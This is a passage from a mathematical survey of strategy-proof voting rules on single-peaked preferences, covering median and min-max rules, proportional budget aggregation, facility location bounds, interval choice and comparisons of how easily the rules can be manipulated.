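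The argument with u still splits the rule into three min-max rules with equal probability, which elect the lowest peak, the highest peak, and the median of the three peaks and fixed ballots at 2 and 4. On the hybrid domain, voters can manipulate each of the three. Suppose a voter ranks 4 first, 2 second and 3 third, and the other two peaks are at 3. The lowest-peak rule elects 3, but she can get 2 by reporting it as her peak. Before the draw, the same lie replaces a one-third chance of 4 with a one-third chance of 2, which she ranks lower. She should therefore be honest only while she doesn't know which rule the committee has drawn.

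### How small the domain can be

Both theorems still hold on single-peaked domains when voters may report far fewer rankings. Roy and Sadhukhan (2019) proved in *A characterization of random min–max domains and its applications* that, on a top-connected single-peaked domain, the unanimous, strategy-proof random rules are exactly the mixtures of unanimous min-max rules. For the thermostat, 18 rankings can therefore be enough for this result to hold.

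Their later paper, *A Unified Characterization of Randomized Strategy-proof Rules* (2020), also covers domains in which some alternatives are nobody's peak. It requires two conditions of a domain. Whenever a possible peak x lies between a voter's peak and some alternative y, she must prefer x to y. For any two possible peaks with no other possible peak between them, the domain must contain two rankings that have this pair on top in opposite orders and otherwise agree. Saporiti's single-crossing domains meet these conditions, and his restriction on fixed ballots carries over to lotteries, since every β_S gives probability only to possible peaks.

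In an extreme case, all voters have single-dipped preferences, like the residents who want a dog park far from their least favourite spot. Only the two ends of the line can be anyone's favourite, so every unanimous, strategy-proof lottery rule chooses between them.

The proof by swaps doesn't work on such small domains, because the rankings it passes through may be missing. Roy and Sadhukhan instead use induction on the number of voters. They begin with the profiles in which voters 1 and 2 report the same ranking, so that the two count as one voter and the theorem for fewer voters applies. They then let the two rankings differ below the peak, and finally move the two peaks apart, one possible peak at a time.

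## 2009 to 2026: proportionality, worst-case cost and robustness

A committee that wants an anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof rule still has to decide where to put its n − 1 phantom voters. It can do so by adding a requirement, for instance that the outcome split a budget fairly or never be too far from any voter. A few preference profiles are often enough to show which rules meet the requirement, or that none does.

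### Splitting a budget in proportion

Let the alternatives be the numbers from 0 to 1, each representing the share of a budget that goes to school A, with the rest going to school B. Suppose 100 families want everything for A and 99 want everything for B. The median peak is 1, so the median rule gives B nothing. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) proposes an axiom that prevents this. A rule is *proportional* if its outcome is k/n whenever k of the n voters have peak 1 and all others have peak 0. School A would then get 100/199 of the budget, just over half.

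**Theorem.** A tops-only rule on the interval from 0 to 1 is strategy-proof and proportional if and only if it elects the median of the n peaks and fixed ballots at 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1.

*Necessity.* Proportionality is defined on the extreme profiles, where every voter is at 0 or 1, the ends of the line. If the voters in S are at 0 and the others at 1, the outcome must be 1 − |S|/n, so β_S = 1 − |S|/n. By Moulin's theorem, only one strategy-proof rule has these fixed ballots. They depend only on the size of S, so the rule is the median in the theorem.

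*Sufficiency.* A median with fixed ballots is strategy-proof. At an extreme profile with k voters at 1, it elects the fixed ballot k/n. ∎

Freeman and colleagues assumed that the rule is anonymous, which leaves n + 1 extreme profiles to check. Jennings and colleagues point out that anonymity is unnecessary, because proportionality already prescribes the outcome at all 2^n extreme profiles. They can also drop the assumption that the rule is continuous, because their voters may hold any single-peaked preferences, whereas the voters of Freeman and colleagues care only about the outcome's distance from their ideal point. Under that narrower assumption, a rule for four voters could replace every outcome between 0.3 and 0.45 with the nearer of these two numbers. The rule would still be proportional, and by Massó and Moreno de Barreda's theorem it would still be strategy-proof, because no fixed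 ballot lies in this gap. However, it would not be continuous.

For four voters, the phantoms at 0 and 1 cancel, which leaves those at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The table compares this rule with one that takes the median of the four peaks and a single phantom at 0.5.

| Voters at 1 | Voters at 0 | Evenly spaced phantoms | Median with default 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
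| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rule with evenly spaced phantoms agrees with the mean at these five profiles, but usually not at others. If the peaks are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the mean is 0.325, but the rule elects 0.3, the median of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

Jennings and colleagues also describe the rule without phantoms. The outcome is the largest y such that at least a share y of the voters have peaks at y or higher. In the example, half of the voters have peaks at 0.3 or higher, but only a quarter have peaks above 0.3, so the outcome is 0.3.

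### How close a strategy-proof rule can get to the mean

Andrew Jennings first studied this rule in his doctoral thesis, and other researchers later rediscovered it while looking for strategy-proof rules that stay close to the mean. Its outcome y is never more than 1/4 from the mean. At least a share y of the voters have peaks at y or higher, so the mean is at least y². At most a share y have peaks above y, so the mean is at most y + (1 − y)y. The outcome therefore differs from the mean by at most y(1 − y), which is largest at y = 1/2.

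No strategy-proof rule for two voters can guarantee an outcome less than 1/4 from the mean. Suppose the peaks are 0 and 1 and the rule elects c. By symmetry, we can assume c is at least 1/2. Now move the voter at 1 to c. The outcome must still be c, because otherwise she could get c, her favourite, by reporting 1. The mean is now c/2, so the outcome differs from it by at least 1/4. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) contains both bounds, stated as 1/2 because it adds the differences for the two projects.

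Jennings and colleagues prove that the same rule, with its evenly spaced phantoms, also minimises the expected sum of squared distances between the outcome and the peaks when the peaks are drawn independently from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. This holds among anonymous, strategy-proof rules that can elect every alternative. The mean minimises the sum for any set of peaks, but it is not strategy-proof. To see why the spacing is even, suppose the outcome is a phantom at x, with k of the n peaks above it and n − k below. The peaks above it are on average at (1 + x)/2 and those below it at x/2, so the expected mean of all peaks is x/2 + k/(2n). This equals x exactly when x = k/n.

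When a budget covers three or more projects, the medians for the separate projects may not add up to the whole budget. Freeman and colleagues solve this by moving all the phantoms up together until they do. Every rule of this kind is strategy-proof for voters who prefer outcomes with a smaller total difference from their own proposal. One of these rules is proportional, and a different one is the only efficient rule among them.

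### Twice the smallest possible distance

The two profiles that bound the distance from the mean also prove an older result. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, ask where to put a facility, such as a library, on a street. Each voter wants it as close to home as possible. The median minimises the total distance. Putting the library halfway between the two outermost homes minimises the longest distance any voter has to travel, but that rule is not strategy-proof, since with two voters it is the average of their peaks.

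**Theorem.** No deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee a longest distance of less than twice the smallest possible one.

*Proof.* Suppose a rule can. Put voter 1 at 0 and voter 2 at 1, and let c be the outcome. We may assume that c is at least 1/2, since the other case is the mirror image. Now move voter 2 to c. The best location is halfway between the voters, where the longest distance is c/2. The rule must keep the longest distance below c, so it has to choose a point strictly between 0 and c. But then voter 2 can report 1 and get c, exactly where she lives. If there are more voters, put all the others at 1/2 in both profiles. ∎

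The proof, which first appeared in 2009, does not require a list of the strategy-proof rules. This helps because, when voters care only about distance, some discontinuous rules are also strategy-proof, and Moulin's theorem does not cover them. We only need to look at what the rule chooses at one profile and use that to construct the next.

The factor of 2 is exact. If the outermost homes are a distance d apart, a library anywhere between them is at most d from everyone, and the smallest possible maximum distance is d/2, at the midpoint. Every efficient rule, from the lowest peak to the median, therefore achieves the bound, so a committee can't use this criterion to decide where to put its phantom voters.

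The worst-off voter's position can also be measured by utility instead of distance. Suppose the street runs from 0 to 1 and a voter's utility is 1 minus her distance from the library. If the homes are at 0, 0 and 1, the median leaves the third voter with utility 0, although a library at 1/2 would give everyone at least 1/2. Walsh shows in *Approximate Mechanism Design for Facility Location with Multiple Objectives* that a rule called MidOrNearest, which takes the median of the n voters' ballots and n − 1 fixed ballots at 1/2, is optimal among deterministic strategy-proof rules for both measures.

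The lowest utility under MidOrNearest is at least two thirds of the best possible. The worst case is homes at 0 and 1/2, where the lowest utility is 1/2 under the rule and 3/4 at the best location. The two profiles from the theorem show that no strategy-proof rule can do better. If such a rule elects c at the first profile, it must elect c again at the second, where the voters are at 0 and c. The lowest utility is then 1 − c, while the best possible is 1 − c/2, so the ratio is at most two thirds when c is at least 1/2.

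### What lotteries add

Procaccia and Tennenholtz also showed that the best possible factor for lotteries is 3/2 if voters want their expected distance to be small. Their rule puts the library at the leftmost and rightmost homes with probability 1/4 each, and halfway between them with probability 1/2. If the outermost homes are a distance d apart, the expected longest distance is d/4 + d/4 + d/4 = 3d/4, which is 3/2 times the smallest possible, d/2.

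The probabilities cancel any gain from exaggeration. If the leftmost voter reports a home e further left, the leftmost location moves away from her by e and the halfway point moves towards her by e/2. The halfway point is twice as likely to be chosen as the leftmost location, so her expected distance stays the same.

The proof that no lottery rule beats 3/2 again starts with voters at 0 and 1. Their expected distances from the library add up to at least 1, so one of them, say the voter at 1, has an expected distance of at least 1/2. If she moves to 2, the library's expected distance from the point 1 must still be at least 1/2, because otherwise a voter at 1 could gain by reporting 2. The point 1 is now halfway between the voters, so a library at distance e from it is at distance 1 + e from one of them. The expected longest distance is therefore at least 3/2, while the smallest possible is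 1.

This lottery is not strategy-proof in the stronger sense that Gibbard introduced. Suppose the homes are at 0 and 1, and the voter at 0 reports −0.2. The halfway point moves from 0.5 to 0.4, so her chance of a library within 0.4 of her home rises from 1/4 to 3/4. If she needs the library within that distance, she does better by lying.

A committee that draws one of several deterministic strategy-proof rules avoids this problem but can't guarantee a factor below 2. With two voters, an efficient min-max rule elects the median of the two peaks and a fixed ballot that depends only on which voter is on the left. If the line is divided into many short stretches, the ballot is very unlikely to fall into some of them, whatever the probabilities of the draw. When the two voters live at the ends of such a stretch, the library is almost always built at one of their homes, so the factor is close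 to 2.

Recent papers study variants of the one-facility problem to which these bounds apply. In *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026), one facility already exists and the rule places another. The best factor for the longest distance is again 2 for deterministic rules, and lotteries can't do better than 1.5. In *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026), facilities can be placed only at locations on a fixed list, which raises the best deterministic factor on a line to 3.

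Two profiles again show why the factor is 3, even with a single facility. Suppose the facility can go only at −1 or 1, and two voters live at −0.1 and 0.1. If the rule chooses 1, move the voter at −0.1 to −2 (the other case is the mirror image). The outcome must still be 1, because otherwise a voter at −0.1 could report −2 and get −1, which is closer to her. The longest distance is now 3, but it would be only 1.1 with the facility at −1. Starting with both voters closer to 0 brings the factor as close to 3 as we like. According to the 2026 paper, drawing a strategy-proof rule at random doesn't lower the factor. For lotteries that are strategy-proof only in expectation, the best result on record is a lower bound of 2.

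### When the rankings behind the peaks are unknown

A committee that collects only peaks doesn't know how its members rank the other alternatives. Nakada and Yoshimura ask which rules can be defended whatever those rankings are, without requiring strategy-proofness. They consider rules that choose a set of alternatives instead of a single one, assume an odd number of voters, and impose three axioms.

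- *Efficiency*: the set contains no alternative if all voters prefer another.
- *Peak-robustness*: if a majority prefers x to a chosen alternative under some rankings with the reported peaks, the rule must choose x as well.
- *Tail invariance*: if two profiles have the same peaks left after we delete one lowest and one highest peak from each, the rule chooses the same set at both.

Peak-robustness must hold whatever the voters' unseen rankings are. Suppose three voters have peaks 1, 3 and 5 on a line of five alternatives, and a rule chooses 3 and 4. The voter with peak 1 prefers 2 to 4, and the voter with peak 3 may too, so the rule must add 2. It must also add 1, because both voters may prefer 1 to 4. Once 2 is in the set, the voters with peaks 3 and 5 may both prefer 5 to 2, so the rule must add 5 and therefore choose all five alternatives. But deleting the lowest and highest peaks leaves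 only the peak at 3, just as it would if all three peaks were 3. Efficiency allows only alternative 3 in that case, so by tail invariance the rule must choose 3 alone here too.

Nakada and Yoshimura state that the median rule is the only one that satisfies all three axioms. For three voters, efficiency and tail invariance are enough, since the last step of the example works for any three peaks. For five or more voters, the theorem is not correct as stated. Suppose five voters choose among three alternatives, and the rule chooses all three if at least two voters have peak 1 and at least two have peak 3, and otherwise only the median. This rule is efficient, and it is peak-robust because it always chooses either every alternative or the Condorcet winner. It is also tail-invariant because, when it chooses all three, deleting one peak at each end leaves a 1 and a 3 among the remaining peaks,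 so any profile with the same remainder also has two voters at each end. The published proof relies on moving an outermost peak inwards without changing the remainder, which is impossible here because a second voter has the same peak.

The conclusion does hold for rules that choose exactly one alternative, for which peak-robustness alone is enough. If such a rule chose anything but the median, a majority would prefer the median, so the rule would have to choose the median as well, contradicting the requirement that it choose only one. The conclusion also holds for rules that can choose several alternatives under a stronger axiom that Nakada and Yoshimura discuss, which forbids choosing an alternative if any other could beat it under rankings with the reported peaks.

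The adversary's power makes a large difference. Nakada and Yoshimura also consider a weaker axiom, under which the rule must choose x if x beats a chosen alternative under *all* rankings with the reported peaks. They prove that a rule satisfies this axiom if and only if it always chooses an interval that contains the median.

Peak-robustness conflicts with proportionality. If three voters have peaks 0, 0 and 1, a proportional rule elects 1/3, although two of the three prefer 0.

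### When the outcome is an interval

Some committees choose a range, such as the opening hours of an office. In Yu's model, each voter reports a favourite interval, and the rule selects an interval. Preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a voter prefers interval A to interval B if A's start lies between B's start and her favourite start, and A's end lies between B's end and her favourite end. For example, a voter whose favourite is 10:00–17:00 prefers 12:00–18:00 to 14:00–20:00. The definition doesn't determine whether she would rather have the right start or the right end.

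For intervals, the *median rule* combines the median of the reported starts with the median of the reported ends, and a committee can no longer freely choose where to put its phantom voters.

**Theorem.** A rule for choosing intervals is efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof if and only if the number of voters is odd and the rule is the median rule.

Yu first proves this for tops-only rules and then, for continuous preferences, removes that assumption with a result by Barberà, Massó and Serizawa.

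*Necessity.* As on a line, an anonymous and strategy-proof rule adds fixed ballots to the reported ones, then takes the median of the starts and the median of the ends. The fixed ballots are now intervals, and if the rule is also efficient, there are n − 1 of them.

1. Suppose some voters want only the earliest possible moment and all the others only the latest. By choosing how many want each, we can make any fixed ballot the outcome. If this ballot has some length, all voters may prefer a single moment inside it, because it ends earlier for the first group and starts later for the other. If the ballot is a single moment somewhere inside the day, all may prefer the whole day, which starts earlier and ends later. Every fixed ballot must therefore be the earliest moment or the latest. The rule then picks the k-th earliest start and the k-th earliest end, for some k.

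2. Let the number of voters be even, say four, and let the office be open at most from 9 to 17. Two voters want 9 to 17, and two want 12 to 13. The starts in order are 9, 9, 12, 12, and the ends are 13, 13, 17, 17. For k = 1 or 2 the outcome is 9 to 13, and for k = 3 or 4 it is 12 to 17.

| Favourite interval | Why she may prefer 12 to 17 | Why she may prefer 9 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 17 | She cares most about the late end | She cares most about the early start |
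| 12 to 13 | She cares most about not starting early | She cares most about not ending late |

Whichever of the two outcomes the rule picks, all four voters may prefer the other, so no k gives an efficient rule. With any other even number of voters, half can take each side.

3. Let n be odd and k different from (n + 1)/2. Yu uses the same two kinds of voter in unequal numbers. If k is smaller than (n + 1)/2, let k voters want 12 to 13 and the others 9 to 17. The k-th earliest start is 9 and the k-th earliest end is 13, so the outcome is again 9 to 13, and all may prefer 12 to 17. The mirror image excludes larger k. ∎

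*Sufficiency.* The median rule is anonymous and strategy-proof. To show that it is efficient, compare its outcome with any other interval, for example one that starts and ends later. At most (n − 1)/2 voters want a later start than the median, and at most (n − 1)/2 want a later end. Together these are at most n − 1 voters, so at least one voter wants neither. For her, the median outcome lies between her favourite and the proposed interval, so she prefers it. The same count works for intervals that differ in other directions. ∎

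With an even number of voters, half may want a later start and the other half a later end, so no voter is left to object. This happens with the four voters in the example when the outcome is 9 to 13.

Groups can still manipulate the median rule when the outcome is an interval, though not when it is a single alternative on a line. Yu proves that every group strategy-proof, tops-only rule for intervals either fixes one end of the interval in advance or follows a single voter within fixed limits.

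The obstacle for even electorates comes from choosing two endpoints at once. Lederer also lets voters report intervals, but the *endpoint-median rule* elects one alternative. It replaces each interval with two ballots, one at each end, and takes the median. If three voters report 1 to 3, 2 to 5, and 3 alone, the ballots are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5, and the rule elects 3. Lederer characterises this rule for both odd and even electorates. One of the axioms applies when a voter removes an alternative from one end of her interval. If that alternative was the outcome, the outcome must either stay the same or move to the new end of her interval. Otherwise it must stay the same.

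## 2016 to 2026: comparing min-max rules by how easily they are manipulated

A min-max rule protects a committee against false reports only if its members understand that they cannot gain by lying and their preferences are single-peaked. Since 2016, economists have compared the rules by what happens when one of these conditions fails. The median ranks near the top in some of these comparisons and near the bottom in others. In this section every rule is unanimous unless stated otherwise, so β_∅ = m and β_N = 1. An anonymous rule then has n − 1 fixed ballots, from b_(n−1), the leftmost, to b_1, the rightmost.

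### Rules under which honesty is obviously best

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy whether the bidders submit sealed bids or drop out one by one as a clock raises the price, but experiments suggest that people see this more easily with the clock. In 2015 Shengwu Li proposed that this is because the clock auction is *obviously strategy-proof*, meaning that whenever a participant has to act, the worst outcome she can get by being honest is at least as good for her as the best she can get by departing from honesty at that point. Suppose a bidder values the good at 4. When the clock stands at 3, staying in until the price reaches 4 can't leave her worse off than dropping out, which gives her nothing. The sealed-bid auction doesn't meet this condition, because an honest bid of 4 may win nothing, while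 a bid of 6 would win the good for free if everyone else bid 0.

A voting rule passes this test if at least one procedure for finding its outcome does. In *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016), Bade and Gonczarowski determine which unanimous rules pass when preferences are single-peaked. For anonymous rules, their theorem simplifies to a short condition.

**Theorem.** An anonymous, unanimous min-max rule has an obviously strategy-proof procedure if and only if its n − 1 fixed ballots all lie at the same alternative.

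To prove necessity, suppose b_(n−1) < b_1, and let voter i be the first whose answer depends on her ranking. If all the other voters report the same x from b_(n−1) to b_1, the outcome is x whatever she reports. So b_(n−1) and b_1 are both still possible after any answer she gives. An honest answer may lead to the one she likes less, and a different answer may lead to the one she likes more.

*Sufficiency.* Let all the fixed ballots lie at c. Ask voter 1 whether her peak is at c, to its left or to its right. If it is at c, elect c. If it is to the right, start at c and move right one step at a time, asking every voter at each step whether to stop there. A voter who lets the procedure run until it reaches her peak gets something between the current alternative and her peak, which is at least as good as stopping now. Voter 1 risks nothing worse than c by saying "right", and any other answer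 leads to c or something further left. The mirror image covers peaks to the left of c. ∎

With two voters there is only one fixed ballot, so every anonymous rule passes. With three or more voters, the lowest-peak and highest-peak rules pass, but the median fails, because half of its fixed ballots lie at each end.

The necessity argument also applies to rules that treat voters unequally. The first voter to answer must have β_{i} ≤ β_(N∖{i}), and she then gets her peak whenever it lies between these two ballots. Bade and Gonczarowski call the resulting rules *dictatorships with safeguards against extremism*. Let voter 1 be the dictator. Every other voter i has two limits, l_i and r_i, and no voter's l_i lies to the right of any voter's r_j. Voter i can stop the outcome from lying to the right of both r_i and her peak, or to the left of both l_i and her peak. Within the bounds that the others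 impose, the dictator gets the alternative closest to her peak. We can read off the fixed ballots from the extreme profiles:

- If S does not contain the dictator, β_S is the lowest r_i among the members of S.
- If S contains the dictator, β_S is the highest l_i among the voters outside S.

When all the limits equal c, this is the anonymous rule with every fixed ballot at c.

The rule for three voters and five alternatives from the section on Moulin's theorem is almost of this type. Its ballots β_1 = 3, β_12 = 2 and β_13 = 3 correspond to l_2 = 3 and l_3 = 2, and β_2 = β_3 = 5 to r_2 = r_3 = 5. But then β_23 should be 5, and it is 4. The rule still has an obviously strategy-proof procedure:

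1. Ask voter 1 whether her peak is 3, 4, 5 or to the left of 3. If it is 3 or 4, elect it.
2. If it is 5, ask voter 2 whether she prefers 5 to 4. If she does, elect 5. Otherwise voter 3 chooses between 4 and 5.
3. If it is to the left of 3, ask voter 2 for her peak. If that is 3 or more, elect 3, and if it is 2, elect 2.
4. If voter 2's peak is 1, ask voter 1 whether hers is 1 or 2. If it is 2, elect 2. Otherwise voter 3 chooses between 1 and 2.

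Voter 1 says whether her peak is 1 or 2 only after 3 is ruled out, because at the start an honest answer could lead to 3 and a false one to 2. In the second step, two voters choose between neighbouring alternatives, a procedure Bade and Gonczarowski call arbitration. They prove that a unanimous rule for single-peaked preferences is obviously strategy-proof if and only if it is a dictatorship with safeguards, possibly with arbitration of this kind. In each arbitration, voters must move in turn, each imposing or declining the one alternative offered to them, and the last voter must be free to choose either. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2020) independently studied the same rules and described them by the coalitions that can hold the outcome at each alternative. In the example, voters 2 and 3 can hold the outcome at 4 only by acting together.

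### Which rankings make a lie profitable

From here on, voters may hold any ranking, but the rule still counts only their peaks along the line. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every unanimous rule that isn't dictatorial can be manipulated. In *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability* (2016), Arribillaga and Massó compare these rules by the set of rankings under which each voter could gain by lying at some profile. One rule is *at least as manipulable* as another if, for every voter, the first rule's set contains the second's. In their paper, the alternatives form an interval of real numbers, and the theorem also covers rules that are not unanimous, which have n + 1 fixed ballots b_n ≤ ... ≤ b_0.

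**Theorem (Arribillaga and Massó, 2016).** Let b and b′ be the fixed ballots of two non-constant anonymous min-max rules. The rule with b′ is at least as manipulable as the rule with b if and only if [b′_n, b′_0] contains [b_n, b_0] and [b′_(n−1), b′_1] contains [b_(n−1), b_1].

Only the two outermost ballots on each side matter, and the first condition always holds for unanimous rules. Sufficiency follows from the voters' option sets. A voter can't gain by misreporting if, for every other alternative the rule can elect, her ranking is single-peaked on the set containing that alternative, her true peak, and the alternatives that can still win after she reports that peak. Wider intervals leave more alternatives open, so fewer rankings meet this condition.

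The proof of necessity constructs a ranking that can manipulate one rule but not the other. Suppose five voters choose among ten thermostat settings, and compare the median, which has fixed ballots 1, 1, 10, 10, with the rule that has fixed ballots 5, 5, 10, 10. A voter ranks the settings 4, 5, ..., 10, 2, 3, 1. Under the median, if the other voters' peaks are 2, 2, 3 and 3, the outcome is 3 when she reports her true peak, 4, and 2, which she prefers, when she reports 2. Under the second rule, the outcome is never below 4 when she reports 4. Her ranking is single-peaked over the settings from 4 to 10, so she can never gain by misreporting. The second rule is therefore not as manipulable as the median.

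For rules that treat voters unequally, the condition involves the part of the line where each voter has influence. Let D_i contain all alternatives from β_(S∪{i}) to β_S, for every set S without voter i for which these two ballots differ. If neither rule is constant or dictatorial, the rule with ballots β′ is at least as manipulable as the rule with β if and only if, for every voter i:

- the part of D_i from β_N to β_{i} lies within the part of D′_i from β′_N to β′_{i};
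- the part of D_i from β_(N∖{i}) to β_∅ lies within the part of D′_i from β′_(N∖{i}) to β′_∅;
- D′_i contains every alternative from β_{i} to β_(N∖{i}), if there are any.

Arribillaga and Massó deduce that giving one voter more dictatorial power makes a rule less manipulable, provided that the two rules are comparable.

On a finite line, the 1999 theorem on maximal domains gives the corresponding condition for unanimous, anonymous rules. A voter with peak p can never gain by misreporting if and only if she prefers y to z whenever y lies strictly between p and z and could be the outcome after an honest report. To the left of p, the condition applies to every such y ≥ b_(n−1), and to the right, to every such y ≤ b_1. Because y lies strictly between two alternatives, it is never 1 or m, so moving b_(n−1) from 1 to 2 or b_1 from m to m − 1 doesn't change the condition. A rule is therefore open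 to manipulation by every ranking that isn't single-peaked if and only if b_(n−1) ≤ 2 and b_1 ≥ m − 1. The median for three or more voters meets this condition, so it is one of the most manipulable rules.

### Manipulations that a voter can see without knowing the other ballots

A voter may need to know exactly how the others vote to profit from such a ranking. In 2020, Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill introduced the notion of an *obvious manipulation* for voters who know only which outcomes are possible after each report they could make. A lie is an obvious manipulation if its best possible outcome is better for the voter than the best possible outcome of an honest report, or if the same holds for the worst possible outcomes. In *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022), Arribillaga and Bonifacio identify the min-max rules that allow no obvious manipulations.

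**Theorem (Arribillaga and Bonifacio).** Suppose there are m ≥ 3 alternatives. A non-dictatorial, unanimous min-max rule has no obvious manipulation if and only if β_(N∖{i}) ≤ 2 and β_{i} ≥ m − 1 for every voter i.

*Sufficiency.* Whatever voter i reports, the alternatives 2, ..., m − 1 all remain possible, because the other voters can obtain any of them by all reporting it. Alternative 1 is either always possible or possible only if she reports 1, and the same holds for m. The possible outcomes are therefore a fixed set plus the peak she reports. An honest report adds her favourite to this set, so no lie has a better best outcome. Adding her favourite can't make the worst outcome worse, so no lie has a better worst outcome either.

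*Necessity.* Suppose β_(N∖{i}) ≥ 3 and β_{i} ≥ 2. Let voter i have peak 1 and rank 2 last. If she is honest and all the others report 2, the outcome is 2. If she reports β_(N∖{i}), nothing to the left of that ballot can win, so she has eliminated her worst outcome. The mirror image covers β_{i} ≤ m − 2 and β_(N∖{i}) ≤ m − 1. If the condition fails but neither case applies, then β_{i} = 1 and β_(N∖{i}) = m, which makes her a dictator. ∎

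For anonymous rules, the condition is b_(n−1) ≤ 2 and b_1 ≥ m − 1. On a finite line, the rules without obvious manipulations are therefore exactly the ones that the largest set of rankings can manipulate. The two comparisons are opposed because of what happens when other voters can bring about many outcomes. A voter with almost any ranking that is not single-peaked can then gain from misreporting at some profile, but no report can guarantee much.

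Rules that are obviously strategy-proof do badly by this standard, because the features that make honesty easy to recognise as the best choice under single-peaked preferences also make useful lies easy to recognise under other preferences. Suppose a committee choosing among five alternatives puts all its fixed ballots at 3. A member with the ranking 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 may get 2, her last choice, if she is honest, but can guarantee 3 by reporting 3. With four or more alternatives, every anonymous rule with all its fixed ballots at one alternative has an obvious manipulation of this kind.

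### Obvious manipulations by groups

Arribillaga and colleagues extend the notion to groups whose members know one another's rankings but not the outsiders' votes. A joint report is an *obvious group manipulation* in either of two cases:

- honesty could lead to some outcome that every member ranks below everything the joint report could lead to;
- the joint report could lead to some outcome that every member ranks above everything honesty could lead to.

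When there are at least three alternatives, only dictatorial min-max rules resist manipulation by every group, so the paper determines how large a group must be to have an obvious manipulation.

**Theorem (Arribillaga and colleagues, 2026).** Let there be at least three alternatives, and let k be smaller than n. Under a unanimous min-max rule that isn't dictatorial, no group of at most k voters has an obvious manipulation if and only if every group C of at most k voters satisfies two conditions:

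1. β_(N∖C) ≤ 2 and β_C ≥ m − 1;
2. however we split C into two non-empty parts A and B, β_(N∖B) = 1 or β_A = m.

To prove necessity, take a smallest group C that violates condition 1. If C has one member, that voter has an obvious manipulation by the theorem for individuals. Otherwise the members can exclude some x with 2 ≤ x ≤ m − 1 by all reporting 1 or all reporting m. Split C into two parts, A with peaks at 1 and B with peaks at m. Both parts satisfy condition 1, so the honest outcomes run from at most 2 to at least m − 1 and include x. If all members rank x last, excluding it is an obvious manipulation. Now suppose a split into A and B violates condition 2. With peaks at 1 in A and at m in B, neither 1 nor m can win. Let every member rank these two above everything else. If they all report 1, alternative 1 becomes a possible outcome, and every member prefers it to every honest outcome.

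*Sufficiency.* By condition 1, C can exclude at most 1 and m. If some report by C excludes m, then β_C < m, and every report in which no member has peak m excludes it too. An honest report can then leave m open only if it is some member's favourite, and she does not rank it below anything. The same holds for 1, so the group can't remove a shared worst outcome. For the group to add a shared better one, the honest outcomes would have to contain no member's peak. Suppose they run from ℓ to u and contain none. Some members, A, then have peaks to the left of ℓ, and the others, B, to the right of u. If the outsiders all report m, the outcome is u, so β_A ≤ u < m. If they all report 1, the outcome is ℓ, so β_(N∖B) ≥ ℓ > 1. This contradicts condition 2. ∎

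For an anonymous rule, the largest protected size is the smallest of three numbers: the number of fixed ballots at 1 or 2, the number at m − 1 or m, and one more than the number at 1 or m. Under the median with five voters, that size is 2. For example, three voters with peaks 1, 1 and m who all rank 2 last get 2 if they report honestly and the other two voters report 2. If all three report m instead, the outcome is m whatever the other two report, and all three prefer m to 2.

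With four or more alternatives, no min-max rule except a dictatorship protects groups of half the voters or more. If one did, we could choose a set D such that both D and N∖D are small enough to be protected. Condition 1 would then give β_D ≤ 2 when applied to N∖D and β_D ≥ m − 1 when applied to D, which is impossible. For odd n, the median protects groups of up to (n − 1)/2, the maximum for a non-dictatorial rule. With five voters, the rule with fixed ballots 1, 2, m − 1 and m also reaches this maximum, so this comparison does not single out the median.

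### How many ballots a voter must know to lie safely

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) proposed measuring a procedure's resistance to manipulation by how much information a cautious manipulator needs. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) applies this measure to voting. Given the ballots a voter knows, a lie is a *safe manipulation* if it never gives her a worse outcome than honesty, whatever the unknown ballots are, and gives her a better one for at least one combination of them. A rule's score is the smallest number of known ballots that can make a safe manipulation possible, or n if none ever is.

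**Theorem (Yoshimura, 2026).** If there are at least three alternatives, an anonymous, unanimous min-max rule with ℓ fixed ballots at 1 and r fixed ballots at m has a score of 1 + min{ℓ, r}.

A voter who knows only k ≤ min{ℓ, r} of the other voters' ballots has no safe manipulation. Let her peak be p, and suppose she considers reporting some q to the right of p. Let C be the number of fixed and known ballots at p or to its left. C includes the ℓ fixed ballots at 1 and excludes the r fixed ballots at m, so k ≤ ℓ ≤ C ≤ n − 1 − r + k ≤ n − 1. Hence n − 1 − C is between 0 and n − 1 − k, the number of unknown ballots. Suppose n − 1 − C of the unknown voters report p and the rest report m. Then exactly n − 1 of the 2n − 2 ballots other than hers are at p or to its left. The median is p if she is honest but lies to the right of p if she reports q, so reporting q isn't safe. The mirror image of this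 argument covers reports to the left of p.

*A safe manipulation with one more.* Let ℓ ≤ r; the other case is the mirror image. Consider a voter with the ranking 1, m, m − 1, ..., 2. Suppose r of the others report 2 and the remaining n − 1 − r report m, and she knows any ℓ + 1 of these ballots. None of them is at 1. Even if she and all the unknown voters report 1, only 1 + (n − ℓ − 2) + ℓ = n − 1 ballots lie there, one short of what the median needs. Her favourite is out of reach. Among the other alternatives she prefers those further right, and reporting m can only move the outcome to the right, so this lie is safe. It can also pay. If the unknown ballots are as described, the n − 1 − r fixed ballots below m and the r voters at 2 make n − 1 ballots below m. Her honest ballot is one more, so the outcome is below m, but if she reports m, it is m. ∎

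With five voters and five alternatives, the median with fixed ballots 1, 1, 5, 5 has a score of 3. Suppose a voter who ranks the alternatives 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 knows that three of the other voters report 2, 5 and 5.

| The unknown ballot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome if she reports 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Outcome if she reports 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

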